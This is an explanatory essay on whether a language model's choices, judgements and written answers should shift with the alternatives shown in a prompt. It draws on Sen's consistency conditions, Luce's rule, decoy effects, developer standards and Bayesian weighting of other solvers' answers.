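# Should a Model's Answer Depend on Which Alternatives It Was Shown?

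## What it means for an answer to depend on the alternatives shown

A language model's prompt often contains competing answers to a question, such as a list of options, a draft by another model, or two replies to compare. Adding or removing one of them can change how the model treats the rest. Economists and philosophers studied the same effect in people long before, and they often introduce it with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A waitress offers him apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she comes back to say there is also cherry, he says that in that case he'll have blueberry.

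The joke works because cherry pie has no bearing on the choice between apple and blueberry. The exchange may never have happened. Morgenbesser (1921–2004), who held a chair at Columbia University, rarely wrote anything and is known for remarks that philosophers retell, as Holt recounts in *Morgenbesserisms* (2009). A reader commenting on Bertram's notice *Sidney Morgenbesser* (2004) proposed a reversed version, in which Morgenbesser orders apple from all three pies, hears that the cherry has run out, and switches to blueberry. This switch is just as odd, so the puzzle applies to removing options as much as to adding them.

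In a parallel case, a user shows an AI assistant two drafts of a resignation letter and asks which one to send. The assistant recommends draft A. The user then adds a third draft, which the assistant ranks last, but it now recommends B over A. Adding a draft that the user won't send seems to have changed the choice between the other two. There could be a good reason for this. For example, the third draft may mention that the boss is an old friend, which favours B's warmer tone. The next section discusses such reasons. The assistant might also have wavered between A and B without seeing the third draft.

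### Choosing, judging and writing

The shown alternatives are the competing answers or options in a prompt alongside the question. They matter in three situations, and "depend" means something slightly different in each.

In the simplest case, the model must choose its answer from a list. It routes a customer's message to one of twenty departments, picks a tool, or answers an exam question. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, which is to label each option with a letter and read off the probability that the model gives each letter as the next piece of text.

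A language model can also serve as a model judge, which scores or compares answers that somebody else has produced, for instance to rank two chatbots. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and scores it. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers and picks the better one. Some judges score many answers in one prompt, which saves money because the items share one set of instructions. Each item gets its own verdict, as in pointwise judging, but the model sees all the other items too. Xie and Alanwar (2026) study this practice in *Judged in Company*. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) likewise models judges that rate items one after another, so that each rating may depend on the ones before it.

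Finally, a model may read other answers, such as another model's draft, a user's guess or its own earlier attempt, and then write its own without having to pick one of them. Seeing these answers changes the model's input but not its menu, since it could already have written any of them. The formal conditions below compare choices from different menus, so they apply exactly to choosing from a list but only by analogy to free writing. For free writing, the natural comparison is with what the model writes when it isn't shown the candidate answers.

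### From menus to odds

The option set is everything a chooser can pick from at once; economists also call it the menu. A choice function $c$ takes any non-empty option set $Y$ and returns $c(Y)$, the option or options that the chooser picks from it. The contraction condition, which economists call Sen's alpha after Amartya Sen, restricts how these picks may change when the menu shrinks:

$$\text{if } Z \subseteq Y, \text{ then } Z \cap c(Y) \subseteq c(Z).$$

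Alpha requires that an option that wins in a large set also win in any smaller set that contains it. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) applies this to the pies. Let $Y$ be all three pies and $Z$ be apple and blueberry. Morgenbesser picks blueberry from $Y$ but apple from $Z$, which violates alpha because blueberry is still available in $Z$.

Alpha deals in winners. Language models give probabilities, and for those there is a stricter condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between two options must not change when a third joins or leaves the set. (Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name concerns group rankings, and requires a group's ranking of two candidates to depend only on how its members rank those two.)

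The standard rule that satisfies IIA comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Under Luce's rule each option has a fixed positive strength, and the chooser picks it with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths in the set:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}.$$

Suppose that A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1.

| | Strength | Only A and B shown | A, B and C shown |
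|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 3 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Probability of B | 2 | 2/5 = 40% | 2/6 ≈ 33% |
| Probability of C | 1 | – | 1/6 ≈ 17% |
| Odds of A to B | | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |

Adding C lowers A's probability by ten percentage points and B's by about seven, but the odds between them stay at 3 to 2. A fall in A's probability is therefore not evidence against IIA. The fall can still matter in practice. For example, software that acts only on answers with a probability above 55% would accept A when the options are A and B, but reject it when C is added.

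Luce also proved the converse. As Teng and colleagues restate it, any rule that gives every option a nonzero probability and keeps the odds between any two options the same in every set must have this form. We can show this by giving one option strength 1 and every other option a strength equal to its odds against that one. Because the odds don't change between sets, these strengths reproduce the probabilities in every set. So we can give each option a single strength that holds whatever else is on the list if the model satisfies IIA, but not if it violates IIA. The rule has a well-known awkward consequence for options that duplicate each other, discussed in a later section.

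Researchers usually measure violations in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, with the nat as the unit. Odds of 3 to 2 in favour of A give log-odds of ln 1.5, or about 0.41 nats. Even odds give 0, and a negative value means that B is more likely than A. Under Luce's rule the log-odds of A against B are $\ln v_A - \ln v_B$, with no term for C, so any true change in them when C is added is a violation of IIA. A shift of half a nat towards A turns a 60–40 split into roughly 71–29.

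*Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the example of a survey question about how important family is in one's life. When the options include "not at all important", a model might put 84% on "very important" and 7% on "not very important". When that barely used option is removed, the figures might become 75% and 15%. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" then fall from 12 to 1 to 5 to 1, a shift of about 0.88 nats. Alpha would not register this shift, because "very important" is the top answer both times.

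The same numbers also violate regularity, a weaker requirement than IIA. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* defines regularity as the requirement that adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one. Every rule that satisfies IIA also satisfies regularity, but a regular rule can violate IIA. In the survey example, adding "not at all important" raises "very important" from 75% to 84%. Luce's rule cannot produce this increase with any strengths, because under that rule a new option can only take probability away from the others.

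### Why a language model has no built-in independence

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product of such steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the answer already written. The shown alternatives are part of $x$. They enter every factor, and changing one of them can change all the factors. When the assistant weighs draft A against draft B, the words of the third draft are among its inputs just as the words of A and B are.

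A model judge's verdict on one item can depend on its earlier verdicts as well as on the other items. In Xie and Alanwar's set-up, a prompt holds 25 items. Before the model writes its verdict on the twelfth, it has read the other 24 items and its own first eleven verdicts. Judging items together in this way assumes that each verdict depends only on its own item, but Xie and Alanwar remark that "nothing in a decoder-only model enforces this". Decoder-only models are the usual kind, which write text from left to right.

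IIA requires each option's score $s_i$ to stay the same when the list changes. The softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, does not guarantee this. It is Luce's rule with strengths $v_i = e^{s_i}$, but any set of positive probabilities can be written in that form. A model that chooses among lettered options computes each score from a token that can attend to the whole list, so the score can change with the list. Models that don't write text can have the same problem. Laya, a small classifier that Khan, Tiwari and R test in *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), processes a text, a question and all the options in one pass and returns a probability for each option. Its final layers let the internal representations of the options influence one another.

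None of this proves that a given model's answers will shift. Training could teach a model to ignore options that don't matter, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model always does so. Teng and colleagues point out that independence holds by construction only if the model computes each option's score without access to the other options, and at a position in the text that does not depend on the list. For every other design, researchers need to measure how much the answers depend on the alternatives shown.

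### Separating the set from the order and from chance

In the example of the resignation letters, the user changed which drafts the assistant saw between the two requests, and perhaps also their order. A change in the answer caused by which alternatives the prompt contains is a set effect, and one caused by their order is an order effect. The answer could also have changed just because the assistant was asked on a separate occasion, since many systems give different outputs to identical requests. Some pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Even a system that always picks the most probable token can vary, because small rounding differences arise when a computer processes several requests together.

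Reordering the options can change enough answers to be mistaken for an effect of which options were shown. Teng and colleagues shuffled the options once and compared the answers with those given for the original order. The shuffle changed 20.0% of answers from Qwen3-8B and 11.9% from Gemma 4 12B, two open models given lettered options. For Jev 1.13 and Mercury Decide, two commercial models built for choosing from lists, it changed 4.7% and 7.6%, while repeating the identical question changed only 1.3% and 0.7%. When the options are all equally good, position alone can determine the choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that all but one of its open-weight models favoured the first option in the menu to some degree, and had to correct for this before estimating any preferences.

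A test of IIA has an order problem even if it keeps the old options in the same order, because the new option has to go somewhere. Putting it first moves both A and B down a place, and putting it between them separates them. Sorting the options alphabetically doesn't help, since the new option still displaces whatever follows it. Averaging over positions solves the problem. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev by asking about A and B in both orders, then adding C and asking in all six orders. They compared averages in which A came before B as often as after it, so that a preference for earlier options cancels out.

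Chance needs a different correction, because averaging makes noise smaller without removing it. Suppose that each measured log-odds value is a true value plus independent noise. The measured shift between two options and three then has an expected square equal to the true shift squared plus the noise variance of both measurements. It comes out above zero even when C changes nothing. Two repeats of the same measurement, however, differ by noise alone, and half the expected square of that difference is exactly the noise variance of one measurement. So Rajput and colleagues repeated the measurements for each option set and computed

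$$y = (\Delta L)^2 - \frac{n_3^2 + n_2^2}{2},$$

where $\Delta L$ is the measured shift in log-odds and $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the differences between repeats with three options and with two. On average $y$ equals the square of the true shift. On artificial data with no real effect it averaged zero, whereas simply subtracting the size of the noise from the size of the shift gave an answer that was too high. The correction is not a nicety here. Run-to-run noise in their main comparisons came to 0.15–0.17 nats, which is more than a third of the whole gap between A and B in the 3-to-2 example.

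Another problem with longer lists is that a twelve-option question may contain wrong options that are harder to rule out than those in a four-option one. Khan and colleagues address this by nesting the option sets, so that each larger set contains all the smaller ones for the same item. The comparison between the correct option and a given wrong option therefore stays the same as the list grows.

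Xie and Alanwar study items graded in batches, and separate the effects of which neighbours an item has, the order of those neighbours, and the item's own slot. They regrade each item after redrawing some of these and holding the others fixed. Reshuffling the same batch changes the order and slot, while drawing a fresh random batch also changes the neighbours. They measure the set effect as the extra disagreement in the fresh batch compared with the reshuffle. They also rename the items' labels and reword the instruction, without changing the batch, to find out how often a verdict flips under changes that should not matter.

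## When a change of answer is reasonable

Measurements like these can show that an alternative changed an answer, but not whether the answer should have changed. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that we can't settle that question by looking at choices alone. Conditions such as alpha compare what someone picks from one menu with what they pick from another. According to Sen, who had formulated alpha himself, two such picks are neither consistent nor inconsistent until we know something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his examples, people do what Morgenbesser did with the pies, but for sensible reasons.

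### What an added option can change

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote the best known of these stories. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Write $x$ for taking nothing, $y$ for the apple and $z$ for the second apple:

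$$C(\{x, y\}) = \{x\}, \qquad C(\{x, y, z\}) = \{y\}.$$

This violates alpha in the same way as Morgenbesser's order. The second apple lets her take the first without taking the last apple, so the norm that had stopped her no longer applies. She has learned nothing new about the first apple.

In another of Sen's stories, a distant acquaintance invites a man to tea, and the man would rather go than stay at home. The acquaintance then mentions that there will also be cocaine, and the man decides to stay at home. He never wanted cocaine, but he has learned something about his host from the offer. Sen calls this the epistemic value of a menu, meaning that a list of options can be evidence about the options on it.

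Luce, whose rule satisfies IIA exactly, published a similar case with Howard Raiffa in 1957. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells it. A restaurant customer is offered steak or fish and orders fish. The waiter then says the restaurant also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak. He had avoided steak because a mediocre kitchen would ruin it, but in his experience only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs.

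He can switch from fish to steak without any change in his tastes. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, a bad one 2, and the fish 6 in any kitchen. If he thinks the kitchen is good with probability $p$, ordering steak is worth $10p + 2(1-p)$, which exceeds 6 when $p$ is above one half. At $p = 0.3$ the steak is worth 4.4, so he orders fish. Learning that the restaurant serves snails raises $p$ to, say, 0.9, which makes the steak worth 9.2, so he orders steak.

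Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate the cases by asking whether we can state what the chooser cares about without mentioning the menu. We can do this for the quality of a steak, which the snails only supply information about, but not for "don't take the last apple". Luce and Raiffa also had an example of the second kind, in which an arbitrator wants both parties to a dispute to fall somewhat short of the best they could have got. Removing one party's most favourable outcomes may make the old settlement the best that party can get. The arbitrator then moves to a different settlement, although the old one is still available. A teacher who marks on a curve also uses a criterion that refers to the whole set.

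Both kinds of reason could apply to the resignation letters. The third draft might contain new information, such as that the boss is an old friend. Or the user might have asked for the draft whose tone is in the middle of those shown, and a third draft can change which one that is. If neither reason nor a similar one applies, the assistant's switch from A to B is as odd as Morgenbesser's.

### Redescribing the options

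One reply to Sen is that nobody in these stories violates alpha, and that the storyteller has merely described the options badly. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two apples. In the tea example, Bossert and Suzumura list four outcomes, from best to worst: tea in a house presumed free of cocaine, staying at home, tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine. On the short menu, "tea" could be the best or the third-best outcome. Once the host has offered cocaine, it can only be the third best, so the guest prefers to stay at home even though their ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed.

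It is hard to decide how much of the menu to include in an option's description. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider including all of it, as in "choosing an apple from a tray that has one apple and ten pears". No option then appears on two different menus, so nobody can violate alpha. Even Morgenbesser's choice becomes rational, since he may simply like blueberry pie when cherry is available. Sen, quoted in Jullien's *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (2013), calls such definitions "quite hopeless" for judging consistency between menus, because they change whenever the menu does.

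Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses a character invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences are circular. He explains that staying at home would look cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If we count these as two different ways of staying at home, his preferences form an ordinary ranking. But anyone's circular preferences could be made consistent by dividing options like this, so a rule against circular preferences would exclude nothing. Broome named this the emptiness problem.

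Broome offers two ways to block it. We could treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could allow the finer description but require Maurice to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home unless they differ in that way. Either way, somebody has to decide which differences are worth caring about, and we can't infer that from the choices alone. Sen had said something close to this.

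James Dreier, another philosopher, suggested asking Maurice about his preferences. On his view, they are rational if Maurice cares in particular about how mountaineering compares with staying at home, and irrational if he never noticed the circle or noticed and didn't care. Mamou objects that the formal test Dreier builds on this idea can fail people who seem rational and pass people for the wrong reason. It is still natural to put the informal question to an assistant that has changed its answer, but the reply is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any switch. A better check is to give the assistant its stated reason without showing it the added alternative. If it says it moved to draft B because the third draft mentioned an old friendship, it should also prefer B when the user mentions the friendship and leaves out the third draft.

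Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a middle course between describing too little and describing everything. For each option $x$, the modeller lays down which menus make choosing $x$ the same act:

$$(x, A) \sim_x (x, B)$$

means that picking $x$ from menu $A$ is indistinguishable, in the respects that matter to the chooser, from picking it from menu $B$. Consistency conditions then apply to the options as redescribed. If every pair of menus counts as the same, we are back with ordinary alpha, and if no two menus do, anything is allowed. They take this relation as given from outside the choices. That keeps the conditions from being empty, provided that the modeller doesn't adjust the relation after seeing what the chooser did.

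### A stable preference under a norm

Bossert and Suzumura handle the apple differently. They leave the options as they are and write the norm down separately, as a list $N$ of forbidden pairs. If $(S, w)$ is on the list, the norm forbids choosing $w$ from the set $S$. The options that remain are the admissible ones:

$$A_N(S) = \{w \in S : (S, w) \notin N\}.$$

A person's choices are norm-conditionally rationalizable if there is one preference relation $R$, where $x\,R\,y$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$, such that for every set $S$

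$$x \in C(S) \iff x \in A_N(S) \text{ and } x\,R\,y \text{ for all } y \in A_N(S).$$

The chooser rules out whatever the norm forbids and takes the best of the rest, using the same ranking every time.

For the apple, let $S = \{x, y\}$ and $T = \{x, y, z\}$, where $x$ is taking nothing and $y$ and $z$ are apples. The only forbidden pair is $(S, y)$, taking the last apple. This leaves only $x$ in $S$, so the guest takes nothing. In $T$ all three options are admissible, so she takes an apple if she ranks either one above nothing. She prefers an apple to nothing in both cases, but she can't politely take one from $S$. When there is no norm, the set $N$ of forbidden pairs is empty and the definition becomes the ordinary one, in which people choose the best option from every set.

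However, the emptiness problem can return through $N$, because Bossert and Suzumura allow any list that leaves at least one admissible option in each set. If we write down a "norm" against every option a person passed over after watching them choose, the definition fits any choices, including Morgenbesser's. So the norm needs support independent of the choices it is meant to explain. At a dinner table, this is etiquette that the other guests would recognise. For an assistant, it might be a user's instruction or a developer's published policy.

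Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that the guest in this model never breaks the norm. A man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may well take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. Most norms have to be weighed against other considerations. In Jullien's version of the story, the guest, Mike, leaves the last apple on the plate but would accept it if the host handed it to him. The option set is the same both times, so a list of forbidden pairs can't distinguish the two situations. Likewise, which of the same two drafts to recommend can depend on what the user has said about them.

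The two groups of economists also disagree about what the formal work achieves. Bossert and Suzumura present it as a peaceful coexistence between Sen's criticism and the standard theory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues answer that nobody can write down the norm, or redescribe the options sensibly, without already knowing what the chooser cares about, which was Sen's point. They seem to be right. They also conclude that when a chooser violates a consistency condition in an experiment, either the experimenter hasn't described the options as the chooser sees them, or the chooser is incoherent, or both, and the violation alone doesn't show which.

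If a language model's odds between A and B shift when C appears in a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), C may have carried information about A or B, or the model may be incoherent. Sen grants in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012) that there are still pragmatic reasons to use consistency conditions. People who test models have a good one, because they can write a C that bears on neither A nor B, so that information from C can't explain a shift in the odds.

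### Once every option has been seen

A proposal from an online discussion, *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tries to keep IIA while allowing for information. The opening post describes three bets:

- A pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2.
- B pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in the digit 1.
- C pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173.

When only A and B are offered and there is no time to factorise the number, A looks better. Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the post puts B's chance of winning at slightly under a quarter, which makes B worth at most £7.50. Option C adds an equation that anyone can check by multiplying three numbers. The equation is true, so the smallest factor is 71 and B wins. B also pays more than C, so adding C changes the right choice from A to B, even though C itself is not chosen.

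A reader replied that someone who has seen C would now also pick B if offered only A and B. Seeing C changed the person's knowledge, and at any fixed moment their preferences satisfy IIA. Another commenter used this idea to propose a weaker condition, under which the choice between A and B must not depend on whether C is on offer, "provided that you had already processed {A,B,C} beforehand". The commenter added that this condition is more limited than the original because nobody can process all possible information in a finite time.

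The weaker condition fits the restaurant and tea stories, but not the dinner one. The restaurant customer who has heard about the snails should order steak even if the snails then run out, and the man invited to tea should stay at home even if the host withdraws the cocaine. But having seen a second apple earlier in the evening doesn't entitle the dinner guest to take the last one. So the proposal handles changes of answer that come from information, but norms that refer to the menu still need something like Bossert and Suzumura's treatment.

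With a language model, a user can separate the effect of the information in the third draft from the effect of being able to choose that draft. The user leaves the third draft in the prompt but says that it is no longer available. If the assistant prefers B when all three drafts are available, but goes back to A when the third is visible but withdrawn, the information in the third draft doesn't explain its preference for B. The comparison isn't perfect, because the withdrawal may itself give the assistant new information.

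### Noisy judgement and the range on offer

The added options so far either conveyed a fact or triggered a norm. Psychologists have mostly studied subtler cases, such as the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often when a plainly worse version of it is added. The worse option appears to add no useful information, and many researchers took the effect as evidence of irrationality. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue that it can be the best response for someone who can't judge values exactly.

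Suppose, for example, that A, B and D come independently from the same pool, and that the chooser knows only that D is worse than A. Three equally likely rankings remain: A-B-D, A-D-B and B-A-D. A beats B in two of them, so learning that D is worse than A raises the probability that A is better than B from one half to two thirds, and the chooser should pick A. If the chooser had known only that D was worse than B, the same reasoning would favour B.

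Howes and colleagues work this out for gambles. Their simulated chooser estimates each gamble's value (probability times prize) with random error and observes, also imperfectly, which gamble has the higher probability and which the higher prize. It then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both observations. They tested this on gambles from an earlier experiment with people. One pair was an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, with expected values of $9.96 and $10.05. The added gamble, or decoy, was either a 78% chance of $10, worse than the first in both probability and prize, or a 62% chance of $13, worse than the second in both. In about 20% of such paired problems, people switched between the two original gambles, each time choosing the one that beat the decoy in both respects.

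The simulated chooser switched in the same direction whenever its estimates of value contained noise, and never did when they were noise-free. Reversals became more frequent as noise in the estimates increased, and less frequent as errors in the comparisons increased. The chooser that used both the estimates and the comparisons also won more than one that used only the estimates, so a chooser with noisy judgement does worse if it ignores comparisons with a third option.

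How far this excuses a language model depends on where the third option comes from. The simulation draws its options at random from a known distribution. Suppose instead that somebody made D in the small example by making a worse copy of A. D would be worse than A whatever A was worth, so the fact that D is worse is no evidence that A beats B, and the probability goes back to one half. Experimenters often build decoys this way, and so can anyone with an interest in the result, as a later section discusses. A chooser that doesn't know where the decoy came from may still be reasoning sensibly from what it can see.

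Whether a change of answer is reasonable also depends on how much the main options differ in value. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) varied the difference in expected value between the main options. The attraction effect persisted when the choice had some consequence but vanished when the difference was large. This is to be expected if people use the third option as a weak clue when the main options are close in value. That account doesn't justify an assistant abandoning a clearly better draft because someone has added a bad one.

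A chooser may also learn from the range of options. In the compromise effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a new one puts it in the middle. Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, suggests that consumers use what is on the market to infer how much a product would be worth to them. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* summarises the idea by saying that people are unsure what they want in absolute terms but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. For example, a hiker might not know how many litres her rucksack should hold, but know that she packs about as much as most people. The 45-litre rucksack is then a sensible guess if the shop sells 30, 45 and 60 litres, and the 30-litre one is a sensible guess if it sells 15, 30 and 45.

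The inference works only if the range reflects what other people buy. In *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008), the economist Emir Kamenica analyses markets where the range does carry this information in equilibrium, so it is rational for consumers to choose by context. A firm may respond by introducing an expensive product of needlessly high quality, at a loss, because it changes what customers infer about the rest of the line.

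Some evidence suggests that information doesn't fully explain human context effects. *Learning What to Want* points out that if people learn lasting facts about their preferences from a third option, they should keep their new choice when the original pair comes back. The paper's own theory, in which value depends on the context, predicts that they will revert. The paper treats researchers' ability to elicit context effects repeatedly as evidence for reverting. That evidence is indirect unless the same people see the same options again, but it is a reason not to assume that every context effect reflects learning. The rational accounts show that a shift can be sensible without establishing that any particular shift was.

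### Four requests to an assistant

An assistant's aims come mostly from the request, unlike those of a dinner guest, who has her own aims and manners. Whether the assistant's answer may change therefore depends on what the user asked. The rest of this section applies the arguments above to four common requests.

When a user asks "Which of these is best?", the answer can change if a better option is added. The order of the existing options should change only if adding the new one introduces a relevant fact or consideration, or if the user's criterion refers to the set of options. The range of options may also reveal something about the user. Someone who lists three laptops, all under £500, has probably indicated their budget. A fourth at £2,000 would suggest a higher one, and the assistant could then reasonably change its view of the first three.

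The best of the options shown may still be bad. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this point about science in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Scientists who accept the best available explanation are choosing among the theories that somebody has thought of, and these may be a bad lot. Before believing the theory they chose, they need a further reason to think the truth is among the candidates. The same problem arises when software reads a model's probabilities from lettered options. Suppose a model would give option A a 20% chance of being correct, B and C 5% each, and 70% to the possibility that all three are wrong. If the format allows only A, B or C, and the model keeps the same proportions, A's probability becomes 20/30, or 67%. That is the probability of A assuming one of the three is correct. An assistant that recommends the best of several poor drafts should therefore add that none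 is ready to send.

When a user asks **"Is this right?"**, the model is judging one answer rather than choosing among several. Another answer can still be relevant. If a sum has one correct answer and the user shows 17 and then 19, any support for 19 counts against 17. The second answer may also come with working that exposes an error in the first. But showing 4,000 next to 17 doesn't make 17 more correct. If the model judges 17 more favorably because the other answer is worse, it is making a comparison that the user didn't request.

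**"What is the answer?"** Candidates in the prompt don't add to the answers the assistant can choose from here, but they can help in two ways. Some can be checked, like the factorisation in the third bet, where multiplying three numbers is far easier than finding them. Once the assistant has checked such a candidate, it can accept it without trusting the source. Other candidates show only that somebody gave that answer. This is also evidence, but its strength depends on how reliable and how independent the source is, and the next section works this out numerically. If the assistant has no view of either, the mere presence of an answer is a poor reason to adopt it.

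When a model grades an essay against a fixed rubric, the other essays in the batch should make no difference, with a few exceptions. Another essay may turn out to be a word-for-word copy, which is information about both. Several students may have read an ambiguous question in the same unexpected way, which could lead the model to revise its reading of the rubric. If the user wants grades on a curve, each grade has to take the other essays into account. Many prompts don't specify which kind of grade the user wants. Asking for a score out of ten suggests a fixed standard, at least when the user plans to compare scores from different batches.

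### Weighing invariance against sensitivity

The case for invariance is strongest when answers affect people who can't see the other alternatives. Two students who hand in equally good essays deserve the same grade, since neither chose which other essays were in the batch. Equal treatment requires this even if the grader's errors cancel out on average, because each student receives only one grade. Invariance also has the practical benefit of reproducibility. Without it, someone who wants to check a verdict later, or compare it with last month's, would have to record and restore every alternative in the prompt.

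Invariance also makes a model harder to steer. If adding a draft can change the choice between two others, whoever supplies the drafts has some control over the outcome. But complete invariance would go too far, because a chooser should sometimes react to how someone has arranged the menu. Bossert and Suzumura mention Sen's example of a government that bans every newspaper but its own. A reader who might have bought the government's paper when others were on sale now refuses to. Similarly, an assistant could notice that a supplier has offered only its own products for comparison, and tell the user.

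Another reason is honesty. When an assistant says draft A is better, the user will take this as its view of the two drafts. If seeing a third draft with no new information would have reversed the verdict, the assistant didn't have a settled view, and it should have called the drafts about equal. The assistant can still change its answer, but its stated confidence should match how easily the answer would change.

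New evidence, new considerations and a user's request for a comparison are all good reasons for an assistant to change its answer. An assistant that never responded to the alternatives would be useless for much of what people ask. It would ignore a correct proof because it had started with a different answer, lose the benefit that Howes and colleagues found in comparisons, and be unable to rank answers when asked.

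Developers have published standards that are relevant here, though not as rules about option sets. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asks that the facts in an answer to an objective question not vary with the user's phrasing, and that the assistant not change its position just to agree with the user. For evaluations and decisions that affect people, it asks the assistant to apply the same standards to similar cases, considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant factors. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, meaning as confident as the evidence supports, and to give honest opinions rather than the ones people want to hear. It also wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not orders.

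Applying these texts to shown alternatives takes some inference. A user's guess placed beside a question is much like a way of phrasing it, so OpenAI's standard implies that the guess alone shouldn't change the facts in the answer. The standard of equal treatment seems to rule out grades that depend on which other essays are shown, when the rubric is fixed. Calibration requires a shift when a candidate answer supplies evidence for one, but doesn't allow a shift without evidence. If a draft in the prompt contains the sentence "this is the correct answer", Anthropic's text implies that Claude should weigh that as a claim by the draft's author. These standards don't settle which factors are irrelevant, and Sen said no consistency condition could settle that by itself.

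Sometimes the two sets of reasons conflict. Suppose an assistant is grading 25 essays one after another, and the fourteenth contains a sound objection to the question that the rubric overlooked. Ignoring the objection would be unfair to its author, and the assistant now also sees hints of the same point in two earlier essays. If it becomes more generous only from the fourteenth essay onwards, the grades depend on the order of the pile. It can take the objection into account and still treat the essays equally by revising its reading of the rubric and regrading the first thirteen, though this means grading about half the essays twice.

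## What seeing other answers does to a model's own answer

Someone else's answer to a question is evidence about the correct answer. Bayes' rule gives the weight this evidence should have, so it is also a standard for judging experiments in which models change their answers.

### How much a candidate should count

Suppose a model gives the answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It then learns that an independent solver answered B. The solver gets 70% of such questions right and gives each of the two wrong answers 15% of the time. The model should multiply each of its probabilities by the chance that the solver would say B if that answer were correct, then rescale the results to add up to one.

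| Correct answer | Probability before | Chance that the solver says B | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

The model should switch to B, even though A will sometimes have been correct. In those cases the switch is a harmful revision, meaning a change from a correct first answer to a wrong one. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the switch is harmful on 9% of such questions and corrects an error on another 21%, so accuracy rises from 60% to 72%. A harmful revision therefore doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly.

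Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the general formula. When a source proposes answer $v$, the log-odds of $v$ against another answer $y$ should rise by

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} - \ln \nu(v \mid y),$$

where $r$ is how often the source is right and $\nu(v \mid y)$ is the share of its errors that land on $v$ when $y$ is correct. In the example this is 0.85 + 0.69 = 1.54 nats, which turns odds of 2 to 1 against B into 7 to 3 in its favour. The model's own initial probabilities don't appear in the formula. They already count through the starting odds, and using them again would count them twice.

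The second term, the chance that the source answers B when A is correct, can matter more than the source's accuracy. Suppose a competition problem's answer could be any of 1,000 whole numbers, and a solver is right 70% of the time, with its errors spread evenly. Its answer of B would multiply the odds of B over A by about 2,300, because it would rarely give any particular wrong number. Real errors are seldom spread evenly. If the solver's mistake is always B when A is correct, the probability of B should rise only to 0.52, with A at 0.44.

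A candidate carries no information about the correct answer if it would have been in the prompt whatever that answer was. For example, a form might always show B as its sample answer. The multiplier is then the same for A, B and C, so their probabilities should not change. A candidate also stops being evidence of the correct answer when someone picks it to get a particular result.

Copies of an answer add no evidence either, so if the prompt contains six copies of one solver's answer, B, the probability of B should still rise only to 0.67. Six independent solvers who all answered B would make B about 5,000 times as likely as A.

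Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much agreeing reports are worth when their errors are partly correlated. Their prompts described two sources that each gave three reports on a yes-or-no question. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the researchers varied the correlation between errors in one source's reports. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports when their errors were uncorrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 when the reports were copies.

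The prompts stated the reliability and the correlation, and some also told the model to count only the first report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases with uncorrelated errors, and their answers got worse because following it meant ignoring good evidence. They got worse by almost exactly the error built into the rule, which implies that their answers without the instruction had been nearly perfect. So some frontier models can do this arithmetic when the prompt includes the numbers, but most prompts don't include them.

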